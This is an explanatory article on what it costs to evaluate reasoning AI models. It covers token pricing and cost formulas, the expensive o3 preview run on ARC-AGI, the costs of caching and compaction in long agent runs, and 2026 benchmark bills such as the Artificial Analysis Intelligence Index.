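# What it costs to evaluate reasoning models with large inference budgets

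## What does an evaluator pay for when testing a reasoning model?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Most use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers run benchmarks on their own models, and outside groups test those models too. These groups include Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on ability and price, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for risks. The computing bill for testing an older chatbot was often a few tens of dollars. Reasoning models cost more to test because they are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, sometimes for a few hundred words and sometimes for tens of thousands, and the evaluator pays for all of that writing.

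### Tokens, prices and effort

Models read and write text in tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts one token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input), because the model has to produce its output one token at a time. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. These are public list prices. They may be far from the provider's own costs, and large customers can negotiate.

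Two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to run on the same text, because they split it into tokens differently. The software developer Simon Willison ran one long prompt through the token counters for two successive Anthropic models and got 5,039 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both, so sending that prompt to the newer model cost 46% more.

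A reasoning model generates reasoning tokens as it thinks. OpenAI hides these from the customer but bills them as output, and says that a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and then a 300-token answer, the customer pays for 3,300 tokens. At $40 per million, that comes to about 13 cents, compared with about one cent for the answer alone. An evaluator can cap the total, but if the model reaches the cap while still thinking, the evaluator pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

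Most reasoning models also have an effort setting that influences how much they think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for the model of that name, from "low" to "max". Each level has its own score and cost, so for an evaluator it is almost a separate model.

### The cost equation

One attempt is one try by one model at one task, from the prompt to the final answer or the budget limit. Its price is

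*cost of an attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price*

An evaluation run takes one model, at one setting, through every task of a benchmark. Evaluators often try each task several times, because the same model can pass once and fail the next time (how many tries a sound result needs is a statistical question for later). So

*cost of a run = tasks × attempts per task × cost of an attempt + grading + computers*

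and the whole evaluation costs the sum of such runs over every model and every setting tested.

Some made-up but realistic numbers show how fast the cost multiplies. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the size of HLE-Diamond, a refined set of very hard academic questions that appears among Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. If each question uses 500 input tokens and 3,300 output tokens, at $8 and $40 per million, an attempt costs 13.6 cents and a run with one attempt per question costs $136. Four attempts per question raise that to $544. Testing two models with the same prices at five effort settings each takes ten such runs, which cost $5,440. That total is too simple because the token count won't stay at 3,300 as effort goes up. If the highest setting used 30,000 reasoning tokens per question, a single-attempt run would cost about $1,216 instead of $136.

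Grading is cheap when a program can compare the answer with a key. When the answer is free text, evaluators commonly have a second model judge it, which adds to the token bill. Tasks that involve running software also need computers. OpenAI charges $0.03 to $1.92 for each 20-minute session on one of its hosted machines, depending on memory, and $10 per thousand web searches. These charges are usually smaller than the charges for tokens. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, costs 70.5 cents, of which 8 cents is for running time and the rest is for tokens.

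Another useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeeded. If the model in the $136 run answered 400 of the 1,000 questions correctly, each correct answer cost 34 cents.

### An early example: o1 and GPT-4o

In early 2025, Artificial Analysis disclosed what it had spent running seven popular benchmarks. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the figures. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, generated more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a separate reasoning stage, generated around 5.5 million tokens and cost $109. The equation explains why the o1 bill was about 25 times as large.

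Artificial Analysis' *o1* page lists the model's price as $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, 44 million output tokens cost $2,640, or 95% of the $2,767 bill. The remaining $127 would pay for at most 8.5 million input tokens.

Artificial Analysis probably tested GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, though the published figures don't settle it. Those were the rates for OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, the version of the model used in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists lower rates of $2.50 and $10. At the lower rates, the output would have cost $55, leaving $54 for input, enough for more than 21 million tokens. That is hard to believe, because o1 used at most 8.5 million input tokens on the same benchmarks. At the higher rates, the output would have cost $82.50 and the rest would have paid for about 5.3 million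 input tokens, which fits.

On that assumption, o1 wrote eight times as many tokens as ChatGPT-4o, and each token cost four times as much. At ChatGPT-4o's prices, o1's 44 million tokens would have cost about $690. The extra tokens therefore raised the bill from $109 to about $690, a factor of a little over six, and the higher prices raised it from there to $2,767, a factor of four. Token count mattered more, but the lower prices would still have cut o1's bill by about three quarters.

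The other results in the same disclosure support this reading. OpenAI's smaller reasoning models had lower prices and cost far less to test. Testing o3-mini at high effort cost $345, and testing o1-mini cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1,485. Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or roughly $430 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or roughly $30 each. The $430 average overstates the cost of testing a typical reasoning model, because o1 alone made up over half of the $5,200.

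OpenAI's o1 was not unusually wordy for a reasoning model. In a later talk, *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025) reported that GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, produced 7 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's seven-benchmark index, compared with 72 million for o4-mini at high effort and 130 million for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All of these figures are out of date. Artificial Analysis lists o1 as deprecated and has since changed its index, and evaluation costs today depend on different models, different prices and often a different kind of test.

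### Three ways to spend more

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. An evaluator limits it with an inference budget, the most a model may use on one task, set in tokens, steps, time or dollars. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways of using this budget. A model can use it serially, in one long attempt where it can explore and fix its mistakes, or in parallel, across several shorter, independent attempts that raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

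Serial spending takes two forms, and their costs differ greatly. The first is longer reasoning before a single answer. On a plain question, this adds little besides output tokens, so twice the reasoning costs about twice as much. The second is taking more steps with tools. The model works as an agent, running a command or opening a file, reading the result, and deciding what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. The software that makes this possible, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, feeds back the results, and manages the model's memory.

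Parallel samples are the simplest to price, because ten samples cost ten times as much as one. The evaluator then has to reduce the ten to a single result. On tasks with an automatic check, a program can look for any sample that passes. On other tasks, a vote among the samples can decide the result. *Which AI reasoning model is best*, by ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, describes voting as a second axis for scaling, alongside reasoning effort. As developers stack such methods, accuracy rises and efficiency falls sharply. Parallel samples enter the cost equation in the same place as repeated attempts, but repeats measure how reliable a model is, while parallel samples, combined with a vote or a check, are meant to improve its results.

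AISI calls a plot of a model's score against its inference budget a capability curve. The curve plateaus where a larger budget adds little or nothing to the score. Testing at a single budget gives one point on the curve, and the evaluator has to pay for each additional point unless they can read it from the log of a longer run.

### Why long agent runs cost so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent takes a step, the scaffold sends the model the instructions, everything it has written so far, and every tool result. The evaluator pays for that input again at each step.

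Suppose the agent starts with *c* tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds *d* tokens. At step *k* the model reads *c* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens. Over *n* steps the total is

*nc + d × n(n − 1)/2*

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and in a long run it far exceeds the first. *Expensively Quadratic*, a post by exe.dev, a company that runs a coding agent, adds that the cost scales with the number of tokens times the number of calls. Reading a large file in one call therefore costs less than reading it in five pieces, although both produce the same history.

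Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the processing of text the model has already read so that they can charge much less when the same text is sent again. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the input price for each later read. The discount is larger on some recent models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, where cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens, one fortieth of the input price.

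In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson prices a hypothetical session at mid-2026 rates. The agent starts with 60,000 tokens of context, and at each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 5,000 from its tools. The costs with caching below are Alderson's figures for Claude Opus 5. The token counts and the costs without caching are calculated from the same assumptions and that model's list price of $5 for input and $25 for output.

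| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, counting every re-read | 2.2 million | 33.2 million |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost without caching | about $11.50 | about $167 |
| Cost with caching | $2.32 | $21.34 |
| Part of that spent on cache reads | $1.04 | $16.31 |

Five times as many steps means fifteen times as much input, or closer to twenty-five times as much if the agent starts from an empty context. Caching cuts the long session's bill to about an eighth, but five times the steps still costs nine times as much, because caching lowers the price of each re-read without reducing the number of re-reads.

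The sums also assume that the cache never expires. If a tool takes longer to finish than the cache lasts, as a slow set of software tests might, the evaluator pays to store the whole history again. Some providers also charge higher rates for long requests. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra, and charges one and a half times the output price, for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Alderson found that the same rule affected an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly cheaper than Claude Opus 5 at 20 steps but 70% more expensive at 100 steps.

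Measurements on real agents match the arithmetic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 attempts. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens per task as models answering single coding questions or chatting about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model examined more closely, cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in both tokens and dollars, even though an output token costs fifty times as much as a cache read at Anthropic's standard ratios. A coding session examined by exe.dev cost $12.93, of which 87% went on cache reads. In the o1 bill, by contrast, 95% went on output.

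The other remedy is compaction, which shortens the history itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. AISI's *Compaction* page, in the manual for its evaluation software, Inspect, also describes summaries, as well as cruder methods such as deleting old tool results or keeping only a fixed share of the messages.

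With compaction, the bill can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If Alderson's agent could shrink its history back to 60,000 tokens after every 20 steps, 100 steps would cost $11.60 (the same as five short sessions) plus the price of writing four summaries. According to AWS's *Compaction* page, the headline token counts for a request leave out the summaries, so an evaluator has to add up the separate entries to find the true total.

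The compaction method can affect the score as well as the bill. A summary can drop a detail that the agent needs forty steps later. But a shorter history may also help, since Anthropic says that the quality of a model's responses degrades as a conversation grows. Two evaluators who give the same model the same token budget may get different results because their scaffolds discard different information.

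## Why was OpenAI's o3 estimated to cost thousands of dollars per puzzle?

OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, is the best-known case of an expensive evaluation. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy. Two who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on ARC Prize's yearly competition. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The o3 preview scored 87.5% at its more expensive setting, and estimates of the cost have ranged from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per puzzle.

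### What ARC Prize measured

The main test used 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the o3 preview at two settings, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 samples, using 33.5 million tokens, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, using 5.7 billion tokens.

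The 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 puzzles, which is 57 million per puzzle and about 56,000 per sample. The 6-sample run also used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The model therefore used more tokens at the expensive setting because it made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length. Samples can run in parallel, which is probably why the time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

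OpenAI has not explained how the system produced an answer from 1,024 samples. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles and wrote ARC Prize's analysis, thought o3 might be searching through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged them, but said this was speculation.

### The same tokens at different prices

The o3 preview had no list price because it was not on sale, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price to estimate its cost. It has done this three times.

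On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted in the blog post *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that ARC Prize put the cost of a second test, with 6 samples on each of 400 public puzzles, at $6,677. That test used 111 million tokens, so ARC Prize initially assumed a price of about $60 per million, the same as o1's output price. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, explained at the time that ARC Prize switched because its first estimate was only a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model than o3. In December 2025, ARC Prize changed the price again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro.

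The table applies each price to the token counts from the 100 semi-private puzzles. The last row is a comparison with a current model, not an ARC Prize estimate.

| Price assumed | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples | All 100 puzzles, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| o1-pro, March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
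| o3-pro, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra output, November 2026 | $40 | $13 | $2,280 | $228,000 |

The cost estimate rose tenfold and then fell by almost 90% after ARC Prize had finished the test. The measured token count stayed the same, but the estimate relied on a proxy price for those tokens, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI spent on computing.

The table shows that the estimate was so high because o3 used so many tokens. The 1,024-sample setting used 57 million tokens per puzzle, which would cost more than $2,000 even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, and the price would have to fall below nine cents per million tokens to match that.

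ARC Prize did not apply its last price change to every row of its table. The row for 6 samples on the 400 public puzzles still shows $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, while the other three rows use $80 per million. As listed, a public puzzle cost $167 and a semi-private one $26, but at $80 per million tokens, a public puzzle cost about $22.

Other published figures also have problems. At launch, ARC Prize gave no cost for the 1,024-sample runs and said only that they used roughly 172 times as much compute as the 6-sample runs. Willison multiplied the 6-sample cost of $6,677 by 172 to estimate roughly $1.15 million for the public puzzles. But ARC Prize's table lists 9.5 billion tokens for that run, only 86 times the 6-sample total, because the samples were about half as long. At the original price of $60 per million tokens, the run would cost $570,000. *ARC-AGI-2*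 (2025), the paper that introduced the next set of puzzles, estimates $200 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $20,000 for the more expensive one. The $200 estimate fits o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 estimate doesn't fit any of the three prices.

The extra samples produced about 12 more correct answers out of 100. At $80 per million tokens, the average cost per correct answer was about $35 with 6 samples and about $5,200 with 1,024. Each additional correct answer cost around $38,000.

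### A limit on spending

ARC Prize already had a spending limit when it tested o3. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) set a maximum of $10,000 and offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new high score. The foundation was concerned that a program with unlimited computing could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying one combination of simple operations after another.

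The 6-sample run counted as a leaderboard result because its cost was under the limit, and that also depended on the assumed price. The run cost about $2,000 at the first price and $2,680 at the latest one, but about $20,100 at o1-pro's price, well over the limit. ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, nevertheless included the run, at $200 per puzzle.

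After the o3 test, ARC Prize began requiring every result to include its cost. The reason, according to the mid-2025 comparison, is that a developer can "buy" accuracy with more computing, so a score without a cost is "marketing, not science". Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from public list prices and caps each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000. It scores a single run rather than an average of several. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes.

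### The released o3 and its missing answers

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview that ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released model could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It did not offer the amount of test-time compute that the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

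ARC Prize tested the new o3 and the smaller o4-mini at three effort levels on 740 tasks. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, most requests timed out or failed, and o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right.

That 82% was useless as a score because the timeouts had removed the harder puzzles, so the remaining 37 were not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Models using less compute were also less likely to solve the puzzles that timed out.

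Counting every missing answer as wrong would not have given an accurate score either. o3 had about 30 correct answers at high effort, so it would have scored about 30%, below its score at low effort. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard. In its mid-2025 comparison, it gave o3 at high effort a score of 60.8%, at a cost of $0.50 per puzzle. The partial result had therefore been about 21 points too high, and counting missing answers as wrong would have made the score about 31 points too low. o4-mini's partial result was also too high. It got 89% of the 29 answers it returned right, and later scored 58.7%.

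When only a few answers are missing, ARC Prize marks them as wrong. At medium effort, o3 returned 93 of 100 answers, so this rule could have lowered its score by at most 7 points. When a model keeps timing out at an effort level, ARC Prize may leave out that level and explain why.

Part of the problem was that ARC Prize's testing software waited for the complete answer to each request, and long reasoning often made requests time out. OpenAI has since added a background mode for such requests, but in June 2026 timeouts still kept ARC Prize from scoring Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort on ARC-AGI-2. Scores at maximum effort are the most likely to be missing, and evaluators need them to tell whether performance has stopped improving with more reasoning.

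### Scores and costs in 2026

Current models outperform the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 for a dollar or two per puzzle. ARC Prize's June 2026 thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 per puzzle and 92.5% at maximum effort for $2.33. The low-effort score is slightly above the preview's best, and the preview cost nearly 7,000 times as much per puzzle at o3-pro prices.

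ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, uses the same puzzle format but is harder for AI. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle, but neither o3 nor o4-mini reached 3% in the April 2025 tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% at low effort for $1.68 per puzzle and 72.1% at high effort for $2.74. ARC Prize also runs a competition on a separate private set, where entries must work offline with limited computing power. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% in the December 2026 results.

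ARC-AGI-3 costs far more per task because its tasks are games. The model gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, one action at a time. This makes it an agent evaluation, in which the history grows with every step. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, and testing it on the 55 semi-private games cost slightly over $10,000, or more than $180 per game.

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better and cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compact long histories. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% less than GPT-6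 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra's list price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Cost of run, standard scaffold | Cost of run, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

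In these runs, more reasoning effort made the evaluation cheaper. ARC Prize attributes this to Astra needing fewer actions to solve a game when it reasoned more, so it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens overall. Extra reasoning can therefore offset its own cost in a long game, although it can only raise the cost of a single-answer puzzle.

The scaffold mattered even more than the effort setting. The best score with the provider adapter cost about $340 per game, while the best with the standard scaffold cost about $475. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. When both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

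It is therefore unfair to compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as many reports do. Constantin notes that Sol's result came from the standard scaffold. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described large gains for Sol from keeping its reasoning and turning on compaction.

The gap between provider adapters and the standard scaffold remains in the December 2026 scores that Faisal reports. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard scaffold, at 81.2%.

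All eight Astra runs in the table cost more than $10,000, and ARC Prize published them anyway. After Claude Opus 4.8 went over the limit in June, the foundation said it would set a hard maximum for each game. If it had held Astra to $10,000 in total, or about $180 per game, some games would probably have ended before the model could finish them.

Cost is also why some older ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on different instructions from the newer ones. In June, ARC Prize found that its original instructions led GPT and Gemini models to return an action without any accompanying reasoning, which limited what ARC Prize could learn from them. It changed the instructions for future tests but did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it expected retesting them to cost about $40,000.

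### Breakthrough or brute force?

Chollet saw the o3 result as a real advance. GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to o3's 75.7%. He did not think o3 was a general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He conceded o3 was uneconomical, but expected the cost of a given level of performance to fall dramatically within months or years.

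Ord was less impressed. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. That is about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord's 10-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He also questioned whether o3 was much better than o1. On ARC Prize's original chart of score against cost, o3 was clearly above the trend set by the o1 models. When its cost was recalculated at o1-pro's price, o3 was barely above the trend, and Ord thought its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and still beat the trend.

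The argument from the chart no longer holds up well because it depended on a price of $600 per million tokens. At $80, the o3 preview is back close to its position on the original chart. Ord's point about training still holds, because OpenAI has not published a test showing how much of the score came from training. The figure of 43 million words also still holds, since it does not depend on the price.

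Chollet's forecast about cost proved correct, but not immediately. The released o3 was cheap, but it scored 60.8%, well below both of the preview's scores. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had beaten the preview's best score for less than a dollar per puzzle. Newer models have probably seen some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in training, since many have been public for years, and this may account for some of the improvement.

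Drawing 1,024 samples per puzzle showed that the o3 preview's score was still rising well beyond the point where most evaluators would have stopped paying. That made it useful as a measurement, though Ord is right that it was an absurd way to solve a child's puzzle.

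## What does it cost to evaluate current models, and can the bill be predicted?

In late 2026, testing a leading model on a broad set of benchmarks costs between a few thousand dollars and a little over $20,000. A single attempt at one very long programming task has cost $2,600. Evaluators can't predict these costs from a price list, because the effort setting, the scaffold and the choice of tasks can each change the total severalfold. A new model with lower prices can cost twice as much to test as the one it replaced.

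### The Intelligence Index

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes version 5 of the company's Intelligence Index, which launched on 27 October and combines scores from nine benchmarks. Two of them, HLE-Diamond and a set of 3,000 factual questions, need one answer per question, and a third has questions about long documents. The other six give the model tools and let it work in steps on office projects, business software, coding, scientific research and physics. The office benchmark, AA-Briefcase, allows up to 500 steps per task. The model attempts some tasks three or five times, so a full run comes to 6,252 attempts.

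The table gives the cost per task for several models on version 5. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated from Artificial Analysis's statement that the model costs about 15% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Effort | Date | List price per million tokens, input / output | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | Nov 2026 | $8 / $40 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | Oct 2026 | $10 / $50 | 49 | $13.04 |
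| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | Oct–Nov 2026 | $10 / $50 | 50 | $10.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Low | Oct–Nov 2026 | $10 / $50 | 38 | $4.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | Oct 2026 | $10 / $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | Oct–Nov 2026 | $10 / $50 | 43 | $1.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | Oct 2026 | $2 / $10 | 55 | $1.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Highest-scoring | Nov 2026 | $2 / $10 | 57 | about $0.94 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points more than GPT-6 Astra. Its list prices are 20% lower, and cached input is 60% cheaper, so it would cost less than $5 per task if it used the same number of each type of token as GPT-6 Astra. Among Google's models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Gemini 4 Neon was about 17% cheaper per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher.

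Changing the effort setting can change the bill tenfold. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. The highest setting is often poor value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained two points by going from extra high to maximum effort, but its output over the whole index rose 68%, from 32.3 million tokens to 54.3 million. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.19 more per task at maximum effort than at extra high and scored one point lower, though that difference may be noise.

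### From cost per task to the cost of a run

The cost per task in these figures is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* explains that the company averages the cost per task within each benchmark, then weights each benchmark by its share of the index. AA-Briefcase has 91 office tasks and the factual test has 3,000 questions, but each makes up 15% of the index, so one office task counts as much as about 33 factual questions.

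Multiplying $26.54 by 6,252 attempts gives about $166,000, which greatly overestimates the cost. The token totals give a better estimate. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens. The output cost $11,000 at list price. The input would have cost $226,400 at the full rate, or $5,660 if every token had been a cache read at $0.20 per million.

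Most of the input was probably cached, as in Alderson's 100-step session, where cache reads made up about 98% of the input. If cache reads made up the same share for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic charged its usual 25% premium to cache the rest, the input would have cost about $11,200 and the whole run about $22,000.

The same assumptions give about $4,800 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which read 1.68 billion tokens at maximum effort. By these estimates, Fable 5.2 cost 4.6 times as much to test as Astra. Its published cost per task is 4.3 times Astra's, so the estimates are probably roughly right.

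The cost per task covers only the tokens of the model under test, so these totals leave out the models that grade the answers, the hosted computers where agents run their code, and staff time. For AA-Briefcase, the graders include Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The company also calculates costs from the cache use it typically sees for a model, rather than the actual use on the day of the test. Its figures are therefore better as estimates of what another evaluator would pay than as a record of its own spending.

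### A moving benchmark

The cost of running the index has risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, a complete run in early 2026 cost $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2 cost $2,304. Both were close to the $2,767 that Artificial Analysis had spent on o1 a year earlier. Fable 5.2's estimated cost of $22,000 is about nine times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

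Some of the increase comes from the tests rather than the models. At the start of September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort. Eight days later, the same model cost $7.63 on a new version of the index, and on version 5 it cost $13.04, all at the same list price.

The new versions contain longer tasks. Until June 2026, the index included command-line tasks with a limit of 1 million input tokens per attempt, counting tokens again each time the model re-read them. The tasks that replaced them had no token limit. Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase in September, then two more agent benchmarks in October that together make up 30% of the index. By November, Fable 5.2 was using about 16 million input tokens per attempt on the six agent benchmarks, assuming that the other three benchmarks accounted for little of the total.

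AA-Briefcase, one of the index's nine benchmarks, can now cost nearly as much to run as the whole index did at the start of the year. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an average of $17.79 per task for that model at maximum effort and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5. For 91 tasks, that is about $1,600 and $2,000.

A change in the calculation may also have contributed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost by the number of tasks. Under the current weighting, the thousands of cheap questions lower the average much less. For Fable 5.2, dividing the estimated $22,000 total by 6,252 attempts gives about $3.50 per attempt, while the published cost per task is $26.54. Comparing costs per task across versions of the index therefore doesn't reliably show how fast evaluation is getting more expensive.

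### Long tasks, grading and hardware

One of the highest published costs for a single attempt comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In its MirrorCode benchmark, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that one attempt at one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and that the model worked for 19 days without human help. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

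In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University. The attempts covered nine models and nine benchmarks. The average attempt cost $1.84, but costs varied widely. The most expensive run on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, cost $2,829, or about $17 for each of the 165 questions HAL used. HAL calculates costs without caching discounts, so an evaluator who used caching might have paid much less.

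On some benchmarks, grading adds substantially to the cost of running the model under test. In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, an agent must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. A second model then graded the work against thousands of criteria. Grading with o3-mini cost another $66 per paper, which brought the total to about $9,300.

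Using o1 as the judge instead of o3-mini would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, twice as much as the attempts themselves. When the researchers compared both judges with human graders, o1 was hardly more accurate than o3-mini.

MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, adds the cost of graphics processors (GPUs). An agent gets 24 hours on each of 75 machine-learning competitions and trains its own models, so one pass through all 75, called a seed, takes 1,800 GPU-hours. In the original 2024 tests, o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per seed. At $15 and $60 per million, those tokens cost about $2,800. Renting the GPUs at $1.50 an hour would cost another $2,700, so lower token prices would reduce only about half of the roughly $5,500 total.

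The table puts these costs together. The two newest totals are the estimates explained above.

| Evaluation | Model and list price per million tokens | Date | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2, max effort, $8 / $40 | Nov 2026 | about $22,000 | Model tokens for 6,252 attempts |
| Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra, max effort, $10 / $50 | Oct 2026 | about $4,800 | Model tokens for 6,252 attempts |
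| MirrorCode | One model, price not given | June 2026 | $2,600 | One attempt at one large task |
| Intelligence Index, older version | Claude Opus 4.6, $5 / $25 | Early 2026 | $2,486 | Full run of ten benchmarks |
| GAIA, on HAL | Most expensive run, list price at the time | 2025 | $2,829 | 165 questions, without caching discounts |
| PaperBench | o1, $15 / $60 | 2025 | about $9,300 | 20 papers, including $1,320 for grading |
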